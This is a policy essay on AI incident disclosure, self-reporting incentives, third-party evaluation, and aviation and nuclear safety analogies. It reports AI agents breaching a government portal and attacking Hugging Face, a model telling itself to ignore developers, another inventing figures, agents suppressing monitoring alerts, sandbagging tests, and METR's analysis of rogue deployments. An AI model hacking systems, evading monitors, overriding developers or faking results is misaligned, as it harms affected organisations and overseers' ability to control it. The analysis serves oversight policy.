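Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how an authority can reward people for reporting their own violations without encouraging more of them. If a violator has a 10% chance of being caught and fined 1,000, the expected penalty is 100. If the authority charges 100, or slightly less, to anyone who comes forward, a violator has no reason to hide. Breaking the rule still costs about as much as before, so the offer barely weakens deterrence. The authority saves the effort of finding those who report, and people who dislike risk benefit from exchanging a possible large penalty for a certain small one.

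An AI company would also consider publicity and the help it might get from others. An illustrative rule is that the company reports when

r + c − b ≤ p(F + c)

Here r is the penalty after reporting, c is the harm from publicity, b is the value of the help gained by sharing, p is the chance of discovery, and F is the penalty if someone else finds the violation. The left side is the net loss from reporting, and the right side is the expected penalty for keeping quiet.

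With F = 100, c = 10, b = 0 and p = 0.2, silence has an expected cost of 0.2 × 110 = 22. Reporting costs r + 10, so the company reports only if r is at most 12. The table shows how this limit changes when c stays at 10 and one or two of the other numbers change.

| Chance of discovery (p) | Penalty if found out (F) | Help gained (b) | Highest penalty at which the company still reports (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
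| 0.2 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 0 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | Does not report even if r = 0 |
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 10 |

If nobody else will discover the incident, F makes no difference, and the company reports only if b covers r + c. Many losses of control could be like this, because the only evidence may be in the developer's own logs. In other cases, help worth 20 has the same effect as raising the penalty for concealment by 100. An overseer that can offer useful technical advice may therefore get more reports without raising fines.

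Tougher penalties cause secrecy when they fall equally on companies that report and companies that hide. Suppose the penalty is 100 in either case, but a company that hides has only a 20% chance of being caught. The company reports only if sharing brings help worth at least 88. If the authority doubles both penalties, the help has to be worth 168, because the penalty for reporting rises by 100 while the expected penalty for hiding rises by only 20. Doubling only the penalty for hiding would have made reporting more attractive. The discount for coming forward matters more here than the overall severity of the law.

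Reporting one incident may also lead investigators to others. Suppose the same company has four more unreported incidents, and disclosing the first would raise the chance of discovery for each of the four from 20% to 40%. That adds 4 × 0.2 × 110 = 88 to the company's expected loss from reporting, so it would keep quiet about the first incident even if r were zero. It might do better to report all five at once, and an overseer could encourage this by offering the same low penalty for every past incident disclosed by a certain date.

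The rule depends on the company knowing what happened, and an AI developer may have to spend a lot to find out. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day in October 2026 to review about 50 petabytes of data for incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated chips, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If every discovery brings a penalty, a company can avoid both the cost of the search and the penalty by not looking. A reporting duty therefore needs a duty to search, because otherwise a company could comply by remaining ignorant.

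### What companies leave out when they audit themselves

*Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2013) describes a field experiment in which Norway's environmental authority randomly assigned some firms to audit themselves and others to an on-site inspection. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have had similar numbers of violations, but inspectors found more violations on site than the self-auditing firms reported.

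This is good evidence that self-audits miss violations, but it does not establish why. A firm might conceal a violation to avoid a penalty, or its staff might not recognise one that a trained inspector would spot. Lower penalties could persuade a firm to report violations it would otherwise conceal, but if its staff don't recognise them, it needs training or an inspector.

Norwegian inspectors also knew what a violation looked like, because environmental permits contain fairly definite rules. AI developers and governments still disagree about which kinds of model behaviour to report. The gap between self-reports and inspections could be larger for AI because companies have more room to interpret the rules. It could also be smaller, if outside inspectors understand the systems less well than the developers.

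### The delay in telling Australia

OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare statistics portal in the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, while researching medical spending. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Services Australia, which owns the portal, did not learn of this until September. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review that began after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Information Age reconstructed this sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November.

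The agency therefore waited 83 days for the news. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done. For at least 29, it knew but had not told the owner. OpenAI had failed to notice the problem during the earlier delay, so only those 29 days can count as a failure to report.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but had since learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and contacted technical staff at the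 agency. Their email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where it remained unread for about 36 hours.

Neither explanation mentions fear of punishment, though a company would be unlikely to volunteer that motive to a parliamentary committee. But this was not simply a case of secrecy. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, so the chance of discovery was low. A company that followed the reporting rule would have disclosed it only if the benefits outweighed the penalty and the bad publicity. OpenAI did disclose it, and then faced a public inquiry and a government review of whether the breach had broken Australian law. It may have valued its reputation or its conscience more than the rule allows for. It may also have thought discovery more likely than Kwon later suggested, because many people were looking for such incidents after the Hugging Face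 attack.

The breached agency was not eager for publicity either. On 18 September, its chief information security officer wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email and two days after the agency had briefed its minister's advisers. An overseer that relies on victims to report what a developer does not disclose could miss incidents that both prefer to keep quiet.

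OpenAI reported faster the next time, alerting the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, Kwon told the committee. He attributed the speed to monitoring training in real time. Public anger may also have helped, and one case isn't enough to separate the two effects. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting, which Kwon thought would set clear expectations for a company that had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary actions.

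### OpenAI's framework for disclosure

By then, OpenAI had published such a standard. Early in September, Reuters reported that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that OpenAI officials had known and decided not to disclose it. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reported OpenAI's reply that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company had signed a European code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that the wiki case did not fit cleanly into either category. OpenAI could therefore decide not to report it without clearly breaking the code.

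On 16 September, in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the company set out how it would handle cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers or users intended. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, described the procedure:

1. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. An employee whom they overrule can appeal to senior leadership.
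2. If a case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI publishes it within six business days. If it needs a minor investigation, the limit is twelve.
3. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer and have no fixed limit. OpenAI may publish an initial notice while it investigates, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details.

The framework makes it easier for an employee to bring up an odd result before anyone can explain it. OpenAI also said it would favour transparency when it was unsure whether an incident was significant. Under its earlier approach, that uncertainty had counted against disclosing the wiki episode. The framework's weak point is that it sets no deadline for incidents that affect other organisations. CNA reported that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on this slower track. The Medicare breach probably would have too,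 although OpenAI says it now notifies affected parties immediately. An overseer would want fixed time limits for both public disclosure and private warnings, because they serve different people.

OpenAI published six cases with the framework. In one, a model wrote instructions to itself to ignore developers' messages. In another, a model looked for exposed access credentials and invented earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. OpenAI said it had observed the behaviour in the last six months, but the earliest case dated from October 2025, so the company may have taken about five months to notice it. OpenAI cautioned that the six cases were not a complete account and did not show how often such behaviour occurs.

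OpenAI still decides which incidents to publish, so a reader cannot tell whether a month with few reports means that little went wrong. The company said it wanted to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Until someone outside the company can compare the published incidents with the internal list, the framework gives the public more information but not a complete record.

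### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about their safety and created a public nuisance. No court has ruled on these claims.

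The suit shows that a prosecutor with legal powers obtained information OpenAI had kept out of the public record. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks.

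In its complaint, California describes OpenAI's response to its subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), which cites the news site CyberScoop. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office said the incidents might be the "tip of the iceberg", and that nobody knew their full extent because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. The state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

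OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to a detailed technical report and an independent one on the Hugging Face attack, as well as stronger safeguards and the disclosure framework. He said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge every major laboratory had identified.

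Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI published a great deal about the Hugging Face attack, but questions remain about the other incidents on its list. By October it had privately notified more than 100 affected organisations, while Inc. Russia (2026) relays California's claim that most of these episodes had not become public. The best test would be whether OpenAI gave Bonta a date, a cause and a list of affected parties for each incident, but the public does not yet have the evidence to judge.

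If Bonta's description is accurate, OpenAI behaved as the reporting rule predicts, publishing cases in a form it controlled while giving little to an official who could punish it. Lawyers commonly advise companies under investigation to say no more than they must. Bonta also used OpenAI's disclosures against it. The Associated Press reported that he cited the company's October report that agents inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that a candid safety report could be used against them in a lawsuit.

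Bonta can reasonably answer that if publishing a report protected a company from a lawsuit, the company could test dangerous models carelessly and avoid liability by reporting it. His case is about unsafe testing and misleading promises, and a state can pursue those without objecting to disclosure. A safe harbour could cover the report itself and still let the state penalise negligent testing. Investigators would then have to prove negligence from other evidence, which is difficult when the developer holds most of it.

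The fixed penalties look small. California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both of the named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than OpenAI said it was spending on one day of its review. A court might count violations differently and reach a much higher total. California also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models. Those demands, and the publicity, probably worry the company more than the fixed penalties.

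### Disclosure since the suit

No available evidence shows whether OpenAI or other developers have disclosed more or less since 16 November. Several weeks is too short a time to establish a trend, and nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents there were to report.

A few signs suggest that disclosure has at least continued. In the week of the suit, OpenAI announced that four independent organisations would get access to its internal models and systems, with public reports to follow, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI linked this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, so the suit may not have caused it. In the safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, which seems to have appeared shortly after the suit, OpenAI also acknowledged that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some monitoring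 and more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, as thezvi notes. OpenAI routinely publishes such reports with new models, and this one may have been largely finished before Bonta sued.

The months before the suit are a little more informative. OpenAI published its framework and six cases after Bonta announced his investigation, and the October report on disabled monitoring after he served the subpoena. The threat of legal action did not stop public disclosure, though it may have changed what OpenAI was willing to give the state. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had also prompted a search that found many more incidents to report, so disclosures could have risen with or without an investigation.

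To measure the effect of the suit, researchers would need to know when each incident occurred, when the developer noticed it, and when it told the victims and the public. If developers took longer to disclose incidents they had noticed after November, that would suggest that fear of punishment was delaying reports, particularly if other developers showed no such change. A rise in the share of incidents that outsiders discovered first would be another warning sign, unless outsiders had begun looking harder. Regulators could also ask for the dates confidentially, as aviation safety schemes do with pilots' reports, so that developers would have less to fear from publicity. Developers now hold most of these dates, and California is suing partly because it could not get answers from one of them about individual incidents.

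## Cooperative safety work: what developers share and what it yields

California can demand documents from OpenAI, and a court can punish the company for withholding them, but neither can obtain an explanation that nobody at OpenAI has. This is the main argument for a cooperative safety partnership, and it applies most clearly to loss of control over AI systems.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. Its researchers still did not fully understand why the models had turned from the test environment to real targets. The government's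 testers needed an explanation as much as the developers did, and a fine would not have produced one.

### Where the evidence and expertise are

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that companies like Anthropic do a significant part of the research on testing models for misalignment internally, and publish it late or not at all. Each company can therefore miss problems that another has already found.

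Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for a public-private partnership in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, an essay for the Hoover Institution. They see no prospect that democratic governments will match the money, staff and institutional knowledge of the leading AI companies. In return, governments can offer classified intelligence about what hostile states are trying to do, among other things. They therefore propose that companies do most of the technical work, while public institutes inside a coalition of allies direct the evaluation of the gravest threats.

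Zelikow and colleagues argue that an institute need not repeat every costly test, but must be able to judge whether a company did its tests well, so that governments do not have to take the company's word. They would keep these evaluators separate from regulators. The evaluators would protect companies' secrets and pass relevant information to national authorities, which would make the rules. They would first write voluntary guidance, which governments could later use to define safe harbours from liability.

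The essay makes a stronger case about developers' expertise than about their motives. It deals mainly with hostile states and criminals using AI, a danger on which an American company and its government largely agree. It also covers loss of control, but in that case the hazard is the company's own product. The essay adds that governments relying on these companies will come to have an interest in their profits, which could make it harder for an institute to report that a profitable model is unsafe.

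Partnership also helps when developers make the same mistake. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a security test. Irregular, the contractor that ran the test, had accidentally given the model internet access. Nolan reports that Irregular described this as the same type of error that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A prompt private warning gives other developers a chance to check their own tests, though in this case it might have come too late to help Meta.

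### Where a developer's interests differ from the public's

A company that wants to avoid accidents may still spend too little on preventing them. Suppose a precaution costs the developer K and lowers the chance of an accident by q. The accident would do total harm H, of which the developer would bear a share s. A developer that considers only its own losses takes the precaution when

K < s × q × H

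The public would want more safety tests whenever they cost less than the expected harm they prevent, which is the reduction in the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm it would cause. If more tests cost $50 million and lower the chance of a $20 billion accident by one percentage point, they prevent an expected $200 million of harm. If the developer would bear only a tenth of that harm, its expected saving is $20 million, which is less than the tests cost, so it skips them.

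A partnership can sometimes close this gap. If an outside expert cut the cost to $15 million, the tests would be worthwhile for the company. They would also be worthwhile if there were evidence that they lower the chance of an accident by three points, because the company's saving would rise to $60 million. But if the tests still cost $50 million and the risk estimate was right, sharing more information would not help. The company would need a rule requiring the tests, a subsidy, or a willingness to accept the loss for moral reasons.

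Competition raises the cost of waiting. If a rival would use the delay to take $100 million in business, the tests cost the company $150 million. An agreement that both would wait could bring this back to $50 million, still more than the company would choose to pay. *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), published by OpenAI, describes this as a collective action problem, in which each developer might prefer to be careful but fears that others won't be. OpenAI suggested that developers build trust by showing how much they spend on safety and by doing joint research. It also said that external regulation can reduce corner-cutting, but doubted that conventional regulators could keep up with AI.

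The parties disagree about disclosure in a similar way. The self-reporting rule in the previous section covers incidents, but the same conflict arises over ordinary test results. Sharing these results could help other developers, though a company can often legally keep them private.

### How the exchange works

Developers and outside evaluators usually follow five steps:

1. They agree on what the evaluator will investigate and whether the result will concern one model or the whole company.
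2. The developer provides access. This can range from an account on a public service to an unreleased model with some safeguards removed, along with internal documents.
3. The evaluator accepts limits on copying or disclosing what it sees.
4. It runs tests and sends back findings, often while the developer can still change the product.
5. One or both sides decide what to publish.

The second step largely determines what an evaluator can find out. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove abilities or block its release, then checked whether it would deliberately do badly. The model scored almost perfectly, which would have been more reassuring to an evaluator who saw only its answers. Apollo could also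 read records of the model's reasoning, and in 52% of samples found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested.

Developers also know how to get the best performance from their models. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on this and asks those who measure capabilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, its coding tool. This help can keep evaluators from underestimating a dangerous model. It also gives the developer influence over its own evaluation, so evaluators need to try other methods too.

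Even with technical help, people still have to judge the results. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated in some of the successful runs, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

Confidential material can also help an outsider check a developer's argument. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the risk from automated AI research, it received answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but said that Anthropic's original evidence alone would probably not have persuaded it. Later evidence, including METR's own tests, did persuade it. The review was more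 useful than simple approval because readers learned that Anthropic had reached a defensible conclusion from inadequate evidence.

### Government testing in Washington and London

The US government made its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. NIST, the US standards agency, announced that its AI Safety Institute would work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release that December, as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes. The US institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

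OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes in unusual detail what this work can produce. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and tested the released version in July 2025. Its experts found two previously unknown security flaws. They first thought an attacker could not use them, but then combined them with a weakness specific to AI agents to create an attack that worked about half the time. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

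The British institute, AISI, worked over a longer period on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Starting in May 2025, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of the safeguards, models without some of their usual restrictions, internal policy guidance, and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that AISI could test the others separately. The teams met about once a week. Each time AISI found a weakness, OpenAI changed the system and AISI tested it again.

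AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining the models that detect misuse. By the end, AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger, because anyone looking for a general way around them would probably trigger enough warnings to lose their account.

These are good results for cooperation, especially because AISI could find some faults that an attacker without inside access would have struggled to discover. Both AISI and OpenAI also wanted the faults fixed. OpenAI loses customers and reputation if criminals take over its products, and it can usually fix a specific flaw without delaying a model for months. If testers found that an entire training method was unsafe, they would be asking the developer for a much larger sacrifice.

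Most of the published detail comes from OpenAI, which had reason to choose a success story. The public bodies have confirmed the general picture. NIST stated that CAISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic had led to concrete security improvements, and the British AI Security Institute said that its work aimed to inform governments and help developers strengthen their systems. Neither statement shows how often a company has rejected a tester's advice.

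By late 2026 the American side of this exchange had become less visible. The administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described a center with no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress had begun asking why.

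The administration has also kept its newer testing rules private. Nolan reports that under a voluntary framework agreed in August, a developer can give the government certain closed models for up to 30 days before release. Reviewers are to keep the models in high-security environments and log access in detail. The companies at the White House meeting saw the framework, but smaller developers and the public did not. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had still not published the framework.

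Keeping a model's weaknesses secret can protect the public, but withholding the evaluation procedure mainly makes that procedure harder to judge. Outsiders who can't see it cannot tell which models a company should submit or what follows from a bad result. A foreign government would also have trouble deciding whether to accept an American evaluation.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

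In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with evaluations they had developed for their own. They ran the tests through each other's developer APIs, and each company relaxed some external safeguards to allow them. They shared results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings, then released separate reports on 27 August.

Anthropic used an AI agent to hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models and looked for harmful tendencies. One of its measures drew on about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns per model and 250 longer ones. Bowman and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users cause harm. All the models except o3 showed at least some sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and in some conversations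 models encouraged apparent delusions.

OpenAI's tests exposed different weaknesses in Anthropic's models. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but less resistant than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to attempts to get round their safety training. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more things up.

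The exercise showed each company how its models behaved in tests chosen by researchers with different priorities. Anthropic, for example, tried unusual settings that OpenAI had not prioritised. Both companies warned against treating the results as a ranking. Anthropic knew its own models better, could not use tests that needed access to private reasoning, and left out o3-pro because that model did not work with its tools. An Anthropic model also scored the results, usually without information on which company's model it was judging.

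Neither company had to reveal an unreleased model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the reports appeared, so readers learned mostly about models it was already replacing. The exercise shows that competitors can exchange useful criticism at modest risk, but it is weak evidence that they would show each other a problem in a model they had not yet released.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR obtained access to unreleased models from four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which was published in May 2026 and covers 16 February to 16 March. Each company provided its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information on how its staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies' internal use of AI as a whole, so it did not have to wait for a product launch.

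METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start what it calls a rogue deployment, a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents were able to start one, whether they might try, and whether existing safeguards would stop them.

- On ability, METR found that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was cheap to check. They were much worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.
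- On motive, agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.
- On opportunity, the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and a capable attacker could disable or fool it.

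METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its access allowed it to set this upper limit on the risk without caveats that earlier projects had needed. The findings also drew on a METR researcher's test of Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company, an early example of an embedded assessment.

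Neither a single company nor a public inspector without access to internal models could have produced this comparison. METR also warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months, a warning that looks prescient. Nolan reports that OpenAI researchers later traced the Hugging Face attack to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. METR's evidence was about two months old by then. Even an excellent periodic assessment can miss what happens between assessments, and METR could not order any company to act on its warning.

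The terms of access explain why the companies agreed to take part. METR wrote a private report for each company and published a company's non-public information only with that company's approval. The companies could not veto the public report as a whole, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier evaluations. They saw a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response.

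Each company could also have withdrawn from the pilot without public notice at any time before approving its information. METR would have mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about the risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

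These concessions matter more for judging any one company than for technical findings common to all four. The report shows that monitoring varied in quality, but a reader would struggle to use it to decide which company to trust. An international overseer working under the same terms could warn governments about a general danger but could not name the company that performed worst.

### The White House accord

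On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out the four commitments on its single page:

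- The company will monitor models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team will check that these controls work and fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor will assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board will oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

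The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The commitments are all voluntary, and the signatories said only that it might make sense to turn them into law over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Two companies could therefore pass an audit after very different examinations.

The auditor's findings go to the company's board, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish the findings or send them to a government. The accord might improve a company's own management without an outside overseer learning anything. Its value to other developers will depend on what the companies share at their meetings.

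Those meetings carry an antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to slow development. Competition law tries to stop rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a joint delay for safety tests may be such an agreement. Companies could still exchange test methods and warnings more easily than release dates, and a government could help by defining which agreements are lawful.

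On 3 December the White House announced deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for their controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have board committees review compliance by the same date. With these deadlines, observers will soon be able to see whether each company has set up the required bodies, but they will need longer to learn whether those bodies find anything and whether managers listen.

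### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. After controllers cleared them to approach, the crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

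The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme for reporting hazards in 1975. Many pilots did not want to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has expertise in aviation but no power to punish pilots, took over the reports in 1976. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports, recently around 100,000 a year.

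A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a form describing what happened. NASA's analysts can call the reporter for details before they remove names and other identifying information. They return part of the form to the reporter as proof of filing and keep no record of the reporter's identity. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or another organisation that can fix it. They also publish a newsletter and a searchable database.

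The immunity is narrower than people often suppose. The FAA generally cannot use a report to punish the person who filed it, but it can investigate the same event with evidence from elsewhere. If it then finds a violation, it will record the finding but waive the fine or licence suspension under these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
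- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned of it.

NASA passes reports about crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached, so the system collects honest mistakes and near misses and leaves the worst cases to investigators. The number of reports does not measure how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to file. It is also hard to calculate how many accidents the system has prevented, since airlines have improved their equipment and training over the same period.

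An AI scheme built on these rules would cover an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment. It would not cover the Hugging Face attack if an overseer classed it as an accident, nor would it protect a manager who knowingly switched off monitoring. Someone would first have to define an AI accident, which is harder than defining a plane crash.

The aviation system also protects individuals, whereas under most proposals for AI, companies would submit the reports. An AI engineer might report something the employer would prefer to keep quiet, and immunity from government penalties would not stop the employer from dismissing the engineer. Anonymity would also be difficult, because only a few companies train frontier models, whereas hundreds of thousands of Americans fly planes. Colleagues might recognise an unusual training run from one sentence. An AI overseer might have to publish general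 lessons and keep the individual reports secret.

### Peer review among nuclear operators

The nuclear industry has few companies and complicated plants, so its methods are closer to what AI oversight would need. Its worst accident in the United States also followed a warning that had not reached other plants. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation reduced the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and escaped serious damage. In March 1979, the same combination led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

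US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. It collects and analyses fault reports from every plant and warns the others. It also evaluates each plant about every two years. A team of roughly 20 people, some on loan from other operators, typically spends two weeks watching the staff at work, interviewing them and checking records. The team discusses its findings with managers, and INPO scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

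INPO keeps the scores and evaluation reports from the public, which encourages staff to speak openly. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission could withhold safety reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. Because the public could not read the reports, it had to trust that someone would act on them.

Several pressures make operators take INPO seriously:

- Chief executives learn at their annual meeting how other plants have scored, so a poor performer loses face in front of its peers.
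- The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and takes the scores into account when it sets premiums.
- The regulator can inspect any plant and shut it down, whatever INPO concludes.
- An accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them, so every operator has a stake in the weakest.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed that peer pressure may fail without a regulator to back it. INPO understood much of what was wrong at the plant and had privately criticised its management for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the regulator ordered a shutdown after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board of directors, and the company's chairman and president left in early 1988.

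AI companies share the fear that one accident could damage them all, and OpenAI cited INPO as an example of how such a fear can lead to cooperation. But AI companies compete for the same customers, whereas most American electric utilities in 1979 had local monopolies and lost little by helping another plant run better. An AI company that explains how it made a model safer may also reveal how to make models more capable. Peer reviewers from rival laboratories would therefore probably have to stick to incident handling, monitoring and security and avoid training methods, even though these may be where the causes of loss of control lie.

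Operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, and it began peer reviews in the early 1990s. Almost every commercial nuclear plant operator belongs to it, including companies in countries that are political rivals. Multinational teams visit a plant and give its operator a confidential report. The reviewers have no legal powers, and no single insurer or strong regulator backs them in every country.

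The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) had been reviewing plants for almost two decades when a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in 2011. Its reviews had focused more on how well staff ran their plants than on whether the plants could survive an extreme natural disaster. After the accident, members agreed to hold reviews about every four years instead of six, and to add emergency preparedness and severe accident management to them. A peer-review body for AI could have similar gaps, because reviewers who share an industry's training and habits may also share its assumptions about what can go wrong.

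## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

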